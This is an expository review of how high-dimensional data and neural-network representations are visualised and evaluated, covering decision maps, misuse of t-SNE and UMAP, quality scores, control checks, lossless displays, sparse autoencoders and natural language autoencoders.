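Here D is the network that rebuilds items, and c is the extra numbers. K is 1 at the chosen place and falls towards 0 farther away, so the rest of the surface hardly moves. In a three-dimensional example with six classes, moving the slider in either direction changed the map and showed how the classifier behaves on both sides of the original surface.

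The intrinsic dimension of everything the surface passed through was about 3 with the slider and about 2 without it. This gain is real but small for data with an intrinsic dimension of 20. The targets also have to be data items, and in the one-colour example no item has a z above 0.1, so even pulling the surface all the way to a target would leave it far below z = 0.5.

In one study, all 15 participants used the slider to make a picture of a dog smile, but they generally failed with cats. The study didn't test whether moving the surface helps people understand a classifier. The researchers note that the controls are less intuitive when the items are abstract lists of numbers, because users can't see what they are pulling the surface towards. Lists of hidden activations have the same problem.

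### Choosing a cross-section

*A Subspace Projection Based Technique for Visualizing Machine Learning Models*, by Bi, Gao and Fang, instead lets users choose the plane. The two axes can be named variables, such as age and body-mass index, or weighted sums of variables, such as principal components. One display shows a single curved cross-section guided by the training data. Another takes many random values of the remaining variables for each pixel and shows the average, a percentile or a histogram of the outputs.

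This would reveal the hidden border in the one-colour example. Suppose the axes are x and y, and z takes random values between −1 and 1. A quarter of these values are above 0.5, so a quarter of the answers at each pixel are yes. A map of the median answer would still show no everywhere, but a map of the average would show 0.25, and a map of the 80th percentile would show yes.

Bi and colleagues applied their technique to models that predict Alzheimer's disease from 104 measurements and to models that predict loan defaults. The pictures sometimes differed between types of model, and Bi and colleagues suggest these differences could help identify errors in some of the models. Axes that are named variables are easy to understand, but 104 measurements make 5,356 possible pairs of axes. As with partial dependence, random values can also produce combinations that never occur in reality.

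### Showing the distance to the real border

A map can also include a warning about what lies off the surface. *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Machado dos Reis, 2026) adds several views of the same map. One shows the approximate distance from each pixel's input to the nearest real border, estimated by searching for the smallest change to the input, in any direction, that changes the classifier's answer. Other views show the distance to the nearest training item and how strongly the inverse projection stretches the space around each pixel.

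For a classifier of handwritten digits, the ordinary map showed high confidence almost everywhere except right beside the borders. The distance view showed whole regions that were close to a border in the original space. When Machado dos Reis added ten mislabelled images from one such region to the 5,000 training images and retrained the classifier, the zones on the map changed.

In the one-colour example, the distance view would show a value of about 0.5 at every pixel, so the user would know a border is nearby. The view wouldn't show what the border looks like, but it would prevent the most serious misreading.

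### Coloured maps and coloured dots

The colour of each pixel in a decision map comes from running the classifier on an input, so it is good evidence that at least one input gets that answer. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that generates and displays the input for any empty spot the user points at. If the tool displays a clearly recognisable 4 where the map has the colour for 9, the user has found a mistake.

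If the surface has no breaks, a zone that is connected on the map is also connected in the original space, apart from details too small for the pixels to show. But two zones that are separate on the map may be connected off the surface, and a class that is missing from the map may still exist elsewhere. A decision map is therefore poor evidence of how many regions a class has or how far an item is from the nearest border.

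Maps are more useful for comparing classifiers. NNInv, SSNP, RBF and iLAMP build their surfaces without using the classifier, so two classifiers can be tested on the same inputs, and any difference between their maps comes from the classifiers. This doesn't work with DeepView, whose surface changes with the classifier.

A simpler alternative is to colour only the projected data items by the classifier's answers. The projection may distort their positions, but each colour shows the classifier's answer for a real input. The plot doesn't show its answers in the gaps between items, and dots can cover one another. In the house-number data, for example, the plot appeared to show a wide band of 3s beside the 1s, but the band was narrower on the map made from Shapley values because the zone for 1 took up part of it.

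Watkin and colleagues conclude that plots of dots can mislead and that their maps fix this, because every pixel has exactly one colour. This solves the problem of hidden dots, but the colour can still be wrong. About 15% of the images on that map lay in the wrong zone. Drawing the dots on top of the map, coloured by the classifier's actual decisions, makes many of these errors visible.

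## Why are projections misread, and which checks help?

People can misread a projection by relying on it for something it doesn't show accurately. For example, t-SNE is good at keeping close neighbours together but largely ignores the distances between clusters, which many users compare. Such misreadings can have consequences outside research. A study that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race, and critics objected that its neat clusters falsely implied that biology determines race. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) describe the case in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* and call the clusters an artefact of UMAP.

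### Seven ways to read a plot

For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers, published in 2008 or later, that use a projection to show data. The papers come from visual analytics, the field that designs interactive charts for analysing data. t-SNE appears in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The researchers sorted the uses into seven tasks, then used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which of the four most common methods suit each task.

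| Task | What the reader wants to know | Better suited |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which items are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Does this item belong to a cluster or to none? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | Which groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are two items? | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability | How distinct are the labelled classes? | PCA, MDS |
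| Cluster distance | Which clusters are alike? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density | How varied are the items within a cluster? | PCA, MDS |

The top three tasks only require the reader to tell near from far, while the other four depend on how far apart things are. Jeon and colleagues count a use as misuse when the method doesn't suit the task. The papers mostly chose suitable methods for the top three tasks but did much worse on the other four. t-SNE was misused the most times and UMAP had the highest share of misuses, but around half of the uses of PCA and MDS were mismatched too. The pattern was similar in papers published after two influential guides, one to t-SNE (2016) and one to UMAP (2019), so the guides' warnings seem to have had little effect.

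These figures count mismatches between methods and tasks, not wrong conclusions. Jeon and colleagues had to grade methods by name alone, because nearly all the papers left out the methods' settings. Even a "better suited" method can be unreliable. PCA kept only 6.6% of the variance of the Wikipedia paragraphs, so distances in that plot are a poor guide too.

The rating for class separability needs particular care with hidden representations. Classes that overlap in a PCA plot may still be distinct in a direction the plot omits, as happened with the hard feature in the small network.

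### What counts as an outlier?

The high rating of t-SNE for finding outliers is based on a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which people identified outliers more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with alternatives such as PCA. This rating can still hold even though Bergam and colleagues proved that no t-SNE plot can show how extreme an outlier is. The study defined an outlier as an item that belongs to no cluster, so readers only have to see that a dot is outside every cluster, even if it is just outside the nearest one.

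The theorem is about an item that is much farther from all the others than they are from one another. It limits how large this gap can become in the plot. Both results can therefore hold for the same plot, which may show clearly that an item is outside every cluster without showing that it is a hundred times farther away than anything else.

The definitions don't remove the whole conflict, though. In the financial records that Bergam and colleagues tested, t-SNE mixed most of the fraudulent records in with the rest, so a reader could not have seen that they were unusual. The researchers also added 1, 10 and 100 outliers to two bell-shaped groups. t-SNE made the outliers look like part of the clusters. PCA kept them visible, but they dominated the plots and made the two groups harder to see.

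Neither kind of plot is therefore a safe way to search for fraud or faulty data. A simpler method is to sort the items by their distance to, say, their tenth nearest neighbour in the original space. This works for an isolated outlier regardless of where the plot would have placed it, but it can miss a tight group of more than ten faulty items.

### Why people choose unsuitable plots

Jeon and colleagues found no stated reason for the choice of method in 44% of the papers. When authors justified using t-SNE, they most often called it faithful to the data, even where they used it to study distances. Some cited its popularity or its clearly separated clusters. One reviewed paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is a reason to expect instability, since the optimisation can stop at different layouts.

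The researchers then interviewed 12 people who regularly use projections. Half worked in visual analytics and half in other fields, such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Their answers point to several causes:

- **Limited knowledge.** Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of these could hardly tell the three apart.
- **Advice from others.** Five had followed colleagues' recommendations. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three familiar methods.
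- **Fear of reviewers.** Three used UMAP because they thought a less common method might attract criticism.
- **Choosing by appearance.** Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings do.

Eight specialists in projection methods gave other explanations. Five blamed the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, because alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. Others pointed out that even survey articles are too difficult for beginners.

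Jeon and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a lack of knowledge, together with little motivation to acquire it. Their interviews also support the explanation that some researchers choose plots because they show clear gaps. If someone tries twenty settings and publishes only the plot with the clearest gaps, even an expert reader can't see the other nineteen. Better teaching wouldn't solve this unless researchers also reported the settings they had tried. The interviews show that these motives exist, but there were too few participants to show how common they are.

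### Different fields make different mistakes

t-SNE is less dominant elsewhere. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, started with 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the methods these papers cited most. But when the researchers closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, PCA was by far the commonest method. The citation count probably understates its use, because many people use PCA without citing the century-old article that introduced it.

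PCA also suits many of these data sets better. Papers that reported the number of dimensions averaged 12 in physics and 19 in business, compared with 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. The biology and chemistry papers used methods like t-SNE and UMAP more often.

The most common task was comparing several clusters, which 65% of the 71 papers did, while only 7% discussed outliers. Cashman and colleagues object that many authors used PCA to look for clusters, although it is less suited to this task, and warn that such clusters may not exist in the original space. However, two groups with a gap between them in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the original data, but a group that looks compact may be widely scattered, or consist of several groups, in the dimensions that the plot leaves out.

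Other errors resemble those in visual analytics. Some authors interpreted distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them, or labelled axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" as if the axes had meaning. Some ran statistical tests on the projected positions instead of the original data.

In many papers, researchers measured something in a new way, projected the measurements, and took a visible separation as proof that the new method worked. One study tried to distinguish three species of turmeric using 42 samples. PCA did not separate them clearly, but a method that uses the species labels did. PCA's failure doesn't show that the measurements lack the information needed to tell the species apart, and the other method's success isn't conclusive either, because a method that knows the labels can separate groups that differ only by chance. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on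 all the dimensions instead, and its accuracy on samples it has never seen would show whether the measurements distinguish the species.

Jeon is an author of both reviews, so their similar views of what counts as inappropriate are not independent.

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers on tools that help people understand and improve machine-learning models. Of these, 16 used t-SNE and 12 used methods such as PCA, UMAP or MDS. Two avoided projections deliberately, one because users found results harder to interpret once the tool lost its connection to the data.

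All 52 papers supported their tools with case studies, in which someone looks at the display and reports an insight. Only 19 described what happened to the model after someone acted on an insight. An expert who sees two classes overlap in a plot and concludes that the model confuses them may be right, but most of these papers offer no evidence beyond the expert's opinion.

### Experiments with readers

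How well people read a projection depends on the method and the task. In the study by Xia and colleagues, participants were best at finding clusters with t-SNE and UMAP, and better at comparing distances between clusters with methods such as PCA. This supports the division in the table of tasks. But readers don't necessarily prefer the plot that suits their task. Two studies cited by Jeon and colleagues, one by Morariu and colleagues and one by Doh and colleagues, found that clear separation between clusters is a major reason people prefer a plot. This preference favours methods that exaggerate clusters.

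People's ratings of a projection measure how easily they can tell the classes apart in the plot, but can't measure whether the classes are equally distinct in the original data, which the raters never see. For example, *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (Icke and Rosenberg, 2012) had 20 people with graduate-level scientific training rate 40 scatter plots of labelled data, without telling them what the data were.

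Evidence that adding a third dimension improves projections is mixed. Tian, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of 2D and 3D Projection Techniques*, summarise earlier user studies. People found flat plots easier to use for text data and better for judging distances between items. Another study found no difference in how well people could separate clusters. In a study of a single projection method, the three-dimensional version was more accurate and made users more confident.

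Tian and colleagues compared 29 projection methods in two and three dimensions on eight data sets. On scales from 0 to 1, the third dimension raised two measures of neighbourhood quality by an average of 0.02 and 0.05, and a measure of distance quality by 0.03. In a data set of wine measurements, nearly all the methods showed the same groups in both versions, but a few linear methods showed the two main groups only in three dimensions. Four data scientists examined the plots and generally found the two versions similar in quality. The three-dimensional plots took more effort because users had to rotate them to find a good view, but they sometimes encouraged further exploration.

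We would expect this small gain from the geometry. When 10,000 equidistant points are projected into two dimensions, the longest distance between points is at least 99 times the shortest. In three dimensions the minimum is about 20 times (the cube root of 10,000, minus 1), which is still a severe distortion.

### Scoring neighbourhoods

Since readers can't see the original space, someone has to compare the plot with it numerically. The simplest measure is the share of each item's nearest neighbours that the plot keeps. Take five items with two measurements each, and a projection onto a line that keeps only the first measurement:

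| Item | Data | Picture | Nearest item in data | Nearest item in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | C | B |
| B | (1, 6) | 1 | A | A |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | A | B |
| D | (7, 0) | 7 | E | E |
| E | (9, 0) | 9 | D | D |

The projection preserves the nearest neighbour for B, D and E, which is 3 of the 5 points, or 60%. It gets A and C wrong because B, which is far from every other point in the data, lands between them in the picture.

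Trustworthiness measures how bad the false neighbours are. Let N be the number of items and k the number of neighbours that count. For each item i, $U_i$ contains the items that are among its k nearest in the picture but not in the data, and r(i, j) is the rank of item j when all the others are sorted by their distance from i in the data. Then

$$T=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{j\in U_i}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

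In the example, k is 1, and B is a false neighbour of both A and C. In the original data, B is A's second-nearest item, which adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum, and C's farthest, with rank 4, which adds 4 − 1 = 3. The sum is 4 and the fraction in front of it is 2/30, so trustworthiness is 1 − 4 × 2/30 ≈ 0.73.

Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, which are near in the data but not in the picture, and takes their ranks in the picture. A and C have lost each other, but each is still the other's second-nearest dot. The sum is 2 and continuity is 0.87. This picture invents neighbours more seriously than it separates them. (Tian and colleagues print both formulas with the number of dimensions in place of N and describe the ranks as coming from the wrong spaces. The versions here are the standard ones.)

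Scores can look better than they are. If a plot puts its dots in random places, a false neighbour has an average rank of about N/2, and for a large data set with a small k the formula gives a trustworthiness of about 0.5. In practice, then, the scale runs from 0.5 to 1. A plot can also score highly without a single correct neighbour. Suppose there are 10,000 items, k is 10, and all the neighbours in the plot are really about the 100th nearest. Trustworthiness is then

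$$1-\frac{2\times(100-10)}{20{,}000-30-1}=0.991$$

Lause and colleagues accepted a similar loss for cell types, but readers can judge whether the loss matters for their own task only if authors also report the share of neighbours the projection keeps.

None of these scores can detect exaggerated clusters, because they depend only on the order of the distances. The impostor blood cells had much weaker clusters than the real ones, but their distances were in the same order, so the same plot gets identical trustworthiness and continuity scores for both data sets.

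An average also doesn't show where the errors are. Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing a method and a quality measure that suit the task, adjusting the settings to improve that measure, and then marking badly placed dots on the plot. This is much better than adjusting the settings until the plot looks good. But in the five-item example, colouring each item by its share of the trustworthiness penalty would mark A and C but not B, the item that is out of place, because B's nearest neighbour happens to be right.

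Readers also interpret the spaces between dots, which these measures don't assess directly. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) proposes a Gap Index to assess them.

### Scoring distances

Stress, the measure that MDS minimises, compares the distances themselves. To make data sets comparable, researchers often divide it by the sum of the squared original distances:

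$$\text{normalised stress}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(d_{ij}-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}$$

For the five items this is 54.7/444 = 0.12, where 0 would be perfect, and all of it comes from the four distances that involve B. Unlike the neighbourhood scores, stress rises when a plot exaggerates clusters, because wide gaps in the plot don't match nearly equal distances in the data.

Stress also depends on the size of the drawing. Doubling the size of the five-item picture raises its stress from 0.12 to 0.60, although the arrangement is the same. Stress is therefore an unfair measure for t-SNE and UMAP, whose plots have no meaningful scale. A fair comparison first resizes each plot to minimize its stress. In this example, enlarging the original picture by 15% lowers its stress to 0.11.

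Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by not using stress. They rank all pairs of items by distance, once in the data and once in the plot, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This removes the effect of size but has the same weakness as the neighbourhood scores, because a plot that exaggerates distances still gets a perfect score if their order is right.

### Why well-separated classes prove little

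People also often colour the dots by class and prefer the plot that separates the classes best. The silhouette score can measure this separation. But this assumes that the classes form distinct groups in the original data, and often they don't.

A silhouette score based on class labels can rank an inaccurate plot above an accurate one. If two classes are completely mixed in the data, an accurate plot mixes them too and scores about 0, while a plot that ignores the data and puts each class in its own corner scores close to 1. If a network's hidden-layer representations of 4s and 9s overlap, the overlap may explain its mistakes, and a plot with two clean clusters would hide it. A class can also consist of several real groups, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, and the score penalises a plot for showing them apart.

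A better measure compares the separation in the plot with the separation in the data, and penalizes a plot for showing too much as well as too little. Label-trustworthiness and label-continuity do this. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as measuring whether a plot introduces or destroys class structure, while allowing a class to occupy several clusters. They can reveal that a plot exaggerates the distinction between known classes, but they can't evaluate clusters that match no label, which are the ones an analyst might hope to discover.

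### Repeating the projection

t-SNE and UMAP involve random choices, so another check is to run them many times. Nylund and colleagues did this with UMAP's standard settings on 31 data sets, usually 1,000 times each. They aligned the resulting plots, because a rotated or mirrored copy is not a real difference, and measured how much the dots still moved. Some data sets gave almost the same plot every time, while others varied a great deal. For one set of points arranged in circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

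The researchers summarised such an ensemble of plots by placing each dot at the median of its positions. For the circles, this showed the clusters in the original data without the need to pick a favourable run. On average, the median plots scored about as well as single runs on most quality measures. But they can also mislead. If an item lands in one cluster in 60% of the runs and in another in 40%, its median position will usually be in the first cluster, which hides the uncertainty. Nylund and colleagues therefore colour each dot by how much it moves between runs, or draw an ellipse around the area where it usually lands. They haven't yet tested which of these displays helps readers most.

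A projection can look nearly the same on every run and still be wrong. When researchers used UMAP to project a single bell-shaped cloud of points in three dimensions, the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to any one of them, and all had the same dense and sparse patches, which the cloud didn't have. Every run started from the same sample, so UMAP turned the same chance variations into the same patches. Repeating the projection would have made someone more confident in a false pattern.

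The remedy is to change the data slightly before each run, by adding a little noise or leaving out some items. Noise of 1% or 5% made the false patches less prominent with little effect on the quality scores. Larger amounts damaged the neighbourhoods, although they improved some measures of the overall arrangement. This version of the check can reveal patterns that depend on a few items or on tiny differences. It won't reveal that a cluster is exaggerated, because a weak but real cluster can look equally strong in every run.

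Fixed starting positions can also make a method look more stable than it is. Wang, Cao and colleagues studied a version of t-SNE for networks and found that layouts differed by roughly 17–27% from one random start to another. This variation interferes with another check, which measures how much the plot changes when a setting is adjusted. If the starting positions change too, it is unclear whether they or the setting moved the dots. The researchers therefore used the same start for every value of the setting. Some layouts then kept changing as the setting increased, while others hardly moved.

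### Projecting shuffled data

An analyst can shuffle each column of the data separately and project the result with the same settings to see what the plot would look like if the variables were unrelated. Repeated runs on the original data can't show this. Shuffling keeps each variable's values but removes any relationship between the variables. If the shuffled data produces clusters as distinct as those in the original plot, the original clusters are not good evidence of a relationship.

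This control helps identify the false patches in the bell-shaped cloud, because the shuffled cloud would have similar ones. It also reveals the effect of choosing plots by their appearance, provided the analyst tries as many settings on the shuffled data as on the original and keeps the most impressive plot of each.

Clusters in the shuffled plot don't always mean that the original clusters are false. Suppose half of the items have the values (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1). After shuffling, about a quarter of the items have each of the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). These four clusters are real, because each variable on its own has two separate values. Shuffling tests for relationships between variables, but clusters can exist without such relationships.

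Shuffling each neuron's values separately is usually too easy a test for a hidden layer. Neurons in the same layer tend to be correlated, and removing these correlations spreads the data out in many more directions, so almost any real representation will look more structured than the shuffled data. Shuffling the coordinates along each principal component separately is a stricter test because it keeps all the variances and correlations. Any difference between the original plot and the shuffled ones must then come from more complicated structure. Such a difference shows only that some structure exists, and the plot may still exaggerate it.

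### Explaining a visible group

If a group passes these checks, the next step is to find out what its members have in common. One technique colours each dot by the original variable that varies least among its neighbours in the plot. When Tian and colleagues used it in their comparison, UMAP had divided the wines into two groups, and the colours suggested that almost all the wines in the smaller group had similar sugar content. In the larger group, some wines were alike in chlorides and others in alcohol.

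DimBridge and VERA, two tools from 2024, explain parts of a projection using ranges of the original variables. In DimBridge, the user selects a group of dots and the program looks for ranges that distinguish the group from other items. VERA divides the plot into regions and labels them with such ranges automatically. An explanation like "alcohol above 12%" is valuable because anyone can check it in the original table, without relying on the plot. If no simple description fits a group, the group may be an artefact of the projection, or it may depend on a combination of variables that the tool can't express.

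With enough variables, however, some description will fit almost any group. Suppose someone picks 5 items out of 20 at random, and each item has 768 unrelated measurements. For a given measurement, there are 16 ways in which the five can be next to each other in the sorted order, out of 15,504 possible choices of five items. The chance that at least one of the 768 measurements has a range containing exactly these five is therefore

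$$1-\left(1-\frac{16}{15{,}504}\right)^{768}\approx 55\%$$

To guard against this, an analyst can set some items aside before making the plot and check whether the description also picks out a distinct group among them.

Hidden representations are also hard to describe, because a range of values for neuron 41 means nothing to a reader. Tian and colleagues left a text data set with 1,000 dimensions out of their test with the data scientists because the colouring technique doesn't suit so many variables. A description of a group in a hidden representation has to use properties of the inputs, such as the first word of each sentence in Olah's translation plot. It can establish what the inputs in the group have in common, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that shared property.

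## Can a high-dimensional representation be explained without projecting it?

Researchers can also skip the projection. Some displays show every number in each item. Other methods turn a representation into a short list of features or translate it into sentences.

### Displays that keep every number

A scatter plot matrix has a small chart for each pair of variables, so 100 hidden neurons need 4,950 charts and a representation with 768 numbers needs 294,528. The matrix shows every number, but each item is a separate dot in every chart, and readers can't tell which dots represent the same item unless the program highlights them. Like partial dependence maps of two variables, the charts can also miss patterns that involve three.

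Parallel coordinates show each item as a single line that crosses one vertical axis per variable. The earlier display of digit probabilities used this method. For example, a pupil might have marks out of 10 in five subjects, with 7 in algebra, 8 in geometry, 3 in drawing, 5 in history and 9 in music. The pupil's line rises slightly from algebra to geometry, drops steeply to drawing, climbs a little to history and ends near the top of the music axis. A reader can get all five marks from the chart, and pupils with similar marks have lines of a similar shape.

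The order of the axes in a parallel-coordinates plot matters because patterns are easiest to see between neighbouring axes. Suppose a classifier answers yes if A + B is greater than 10, and both axes run from 0 to 10. If the axes are next to each other, a line's height halfway between them is the average of A and B, so only the yes lines pass above 5 there. With a third axis between A and B, this pattern disappears. Putting every pair of axes side by side takes at least three orders for five axes, 50 for 100 and 384 for 768.

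### The case for lossless displays

The computer scientist Boris Kovalerchuk has developed a family of lossless displays called General Line Coordinates, whose axes can be parallel, bent, overlapping or end to end. *Full High-Dimensional Intelligible Learning in 2-D Lossless Visualization Space* (Kovalerchuk and Phan, 2023) describes versions that save space by using both the horizontal and vertical position of each point. An item with seven numbers then needs four points and three connecting lines, while parallel coordinates need seven points and six lines.

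In one version, each new pair of values starts from the previous point, so the position of the pair $(x_i, x_j)$ is

$$L(x_i,x_j)=(x_1+x_3+\dots+x_i,\;\;x_2+x_4+\dots+x_j)$$

One patient in a breast-cancer data set has the values 5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1. The display draws this patient as a line through (5, 1), (6, 2), (8, 3), (11, 4) and (12, 5). The first point gives the first two values, and subtracting each point from the next gives the rest, so no information is lost. Kovalerchuk and Phan search such displays for rectangles that contain points from only one class. Of the 683 cases, one rectangle contained points from 382 benign cases and no malignant ones, which gives a simple rule for recognising many benign cases.

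Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) give the main argument for this approach in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*. They call an explanation a quasi-explanation if it uses terms foreign to the field in question, such as distances, weights or hidden layers. Doctors understand blood pressure and temperature, but a weighted sum of the two has no medical meaning. The weights also depend on the units, so changing a length from decimetres to metres can change which variable looks more important. Both objections apply to PCA plots of mixed measurements. Kovalerchuk, Datia and colleagues (2022) add in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with Artificial Intelligence* that people can draw a classifier's boundary in many dimensions without reducing the data first. The A + B example shows that this can work, at least for a simple rule and a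 suitable order of axes.

However, "lossless" only means that readers can recover each item, and the patterns they notice may depend on much less information. In the version above, positions are sums of different variables, so a rectangle describes a range of sums, which the 2020 survey objects to. Kovalerchuk and Phan also propose a linear classifier that uses only the endpoint of each line, though they allow for adding other points. The patient's endpoint, (12, 5), gives the sum of the odd-numbered values and the sum of the even-numbered ones, so another patient with the first and third values swapped would have the same endpoint. The classifier therefore relies on a two-dimensional projection, even though the full line contains the information that the endpoint leaves out.

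The survey accepts that clutter and overlapping lines remain a problem, and Kovalerchuk and Phan note that finding the best display means testing several arrangements and orders. The problem is much worse for hidden representations. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 768 axes would be 2.5 pixels apart, and 10,000 items would put an average of nine lines through every pixel of each axis. A bigger screen would reduce the clutter, but the axes would still be unnamed neurons in an arbitrary order. Lossless displays suit a table with perhaps a dozen named variables, but researchers need to find meaningful components before they can explain a hidden representation.

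### Splitting a representation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to find such components. It copies a representation by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Its encoder turns the representation h into the list f, and its decoder uses f to rebuild h:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

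$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are used at once. Each column of $W_d$ gives one feature's direction in the original space and is usually fixed at length 1.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the third feature. If this feature is active only on French text, a reader can interpret h as a sign of French text instead of trying to interpret the numbers 3 and 4.

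People find out what a feature means by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which are usually pieces of text they can read directly. But the autoencoder that produces the features increases the number of dimensions instead of reducing it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* explains that an autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many to interpret by hand. It therefore uses language models to write the descriptions and introduces five techniques for scoring them. Even a description that fits the strongest examples well may not fit inputs that activate the feature weakly.

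A list of separate features also doesn't show how they are arranged. Engels and colleagues needed a group of features to capture the circle formed by the weekdays, and used PCA to see it. Researchers also use UMAP to map features, with one dot for each feature's direction. Each direction is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the clusters and gaps in these maps are no more reliable than in other UMAP plots. A safer way to find related features is to calculate the angles between their directions in the original space and list the features with the smallest angles between them.

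### What reconstruction leaves out

The sparsity penalty sets weak features to zero. If a feature has strength $a$ and its direction is perpendicular to the other features' directions, the autoencoder chooses its estimate $f$ of that strength to minimise $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$. The best value of $f$ is $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 5 shrinks to 4.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero, even if the weaker feature strongly affects the model's output.

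The reconstruction error also favours features with high variance. In the small network with an easy and a hard feature, an autoencoder that can represent only one feature would keep the easy one, as PCA does, because leaving it out would add far more to the error. An autoencoder with more features has less of this bias, but leaving out a rare feature still adds little to an error averaged over all the training data.

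The parts of a representation that an autoencoder misses can matter a great deal. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that when the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time replaces a language model's representation at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because papers reported the loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. The estimate is two years old, but the test is still a good one. Researchers are still developing autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variant in June.

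Sparse autoencoders may be less necessary than researchers assumed. They became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly due to fixable problems with early models and tools. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. In a model with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% were.

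Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence from language models, where removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Those activations could still matter for rare inputs, and testingthewaters points out that people wanted interpretability partly to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. Even if neurons are readable, the individual numbers in the representation that a transformer passes from one block to the next may still mean nothing, because that representation adds together the outputs of many neurons.

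### Translating activations into text

Some researchers train a language model to describe a representation in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training data pair activations with questions and answers, so researchers need cases where they already know the answer, for instance because they told the other model what to talk about. A question can also give the answer away, so a model asked whether the activations represent the user as Russian may simply guess yes.

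A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model reads some text and produces an activation h, the list of numbers at one layer for one token.
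2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce h again.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor get close to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

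A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first rescaled all the activations to the same length so that differences in length couldn't dominate the score. Their autoencoders scored 0.6–0.8.

Descriptions can score well without making sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This raised the score to 0.3–0.4 and kept the later descriptions readable. The descriptions sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because these summaries did.

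The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million tokens.

### Testing the translations

The verbalizer and reconstructor could have learned a private code that carries the information in paragraph order or odd word choices. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

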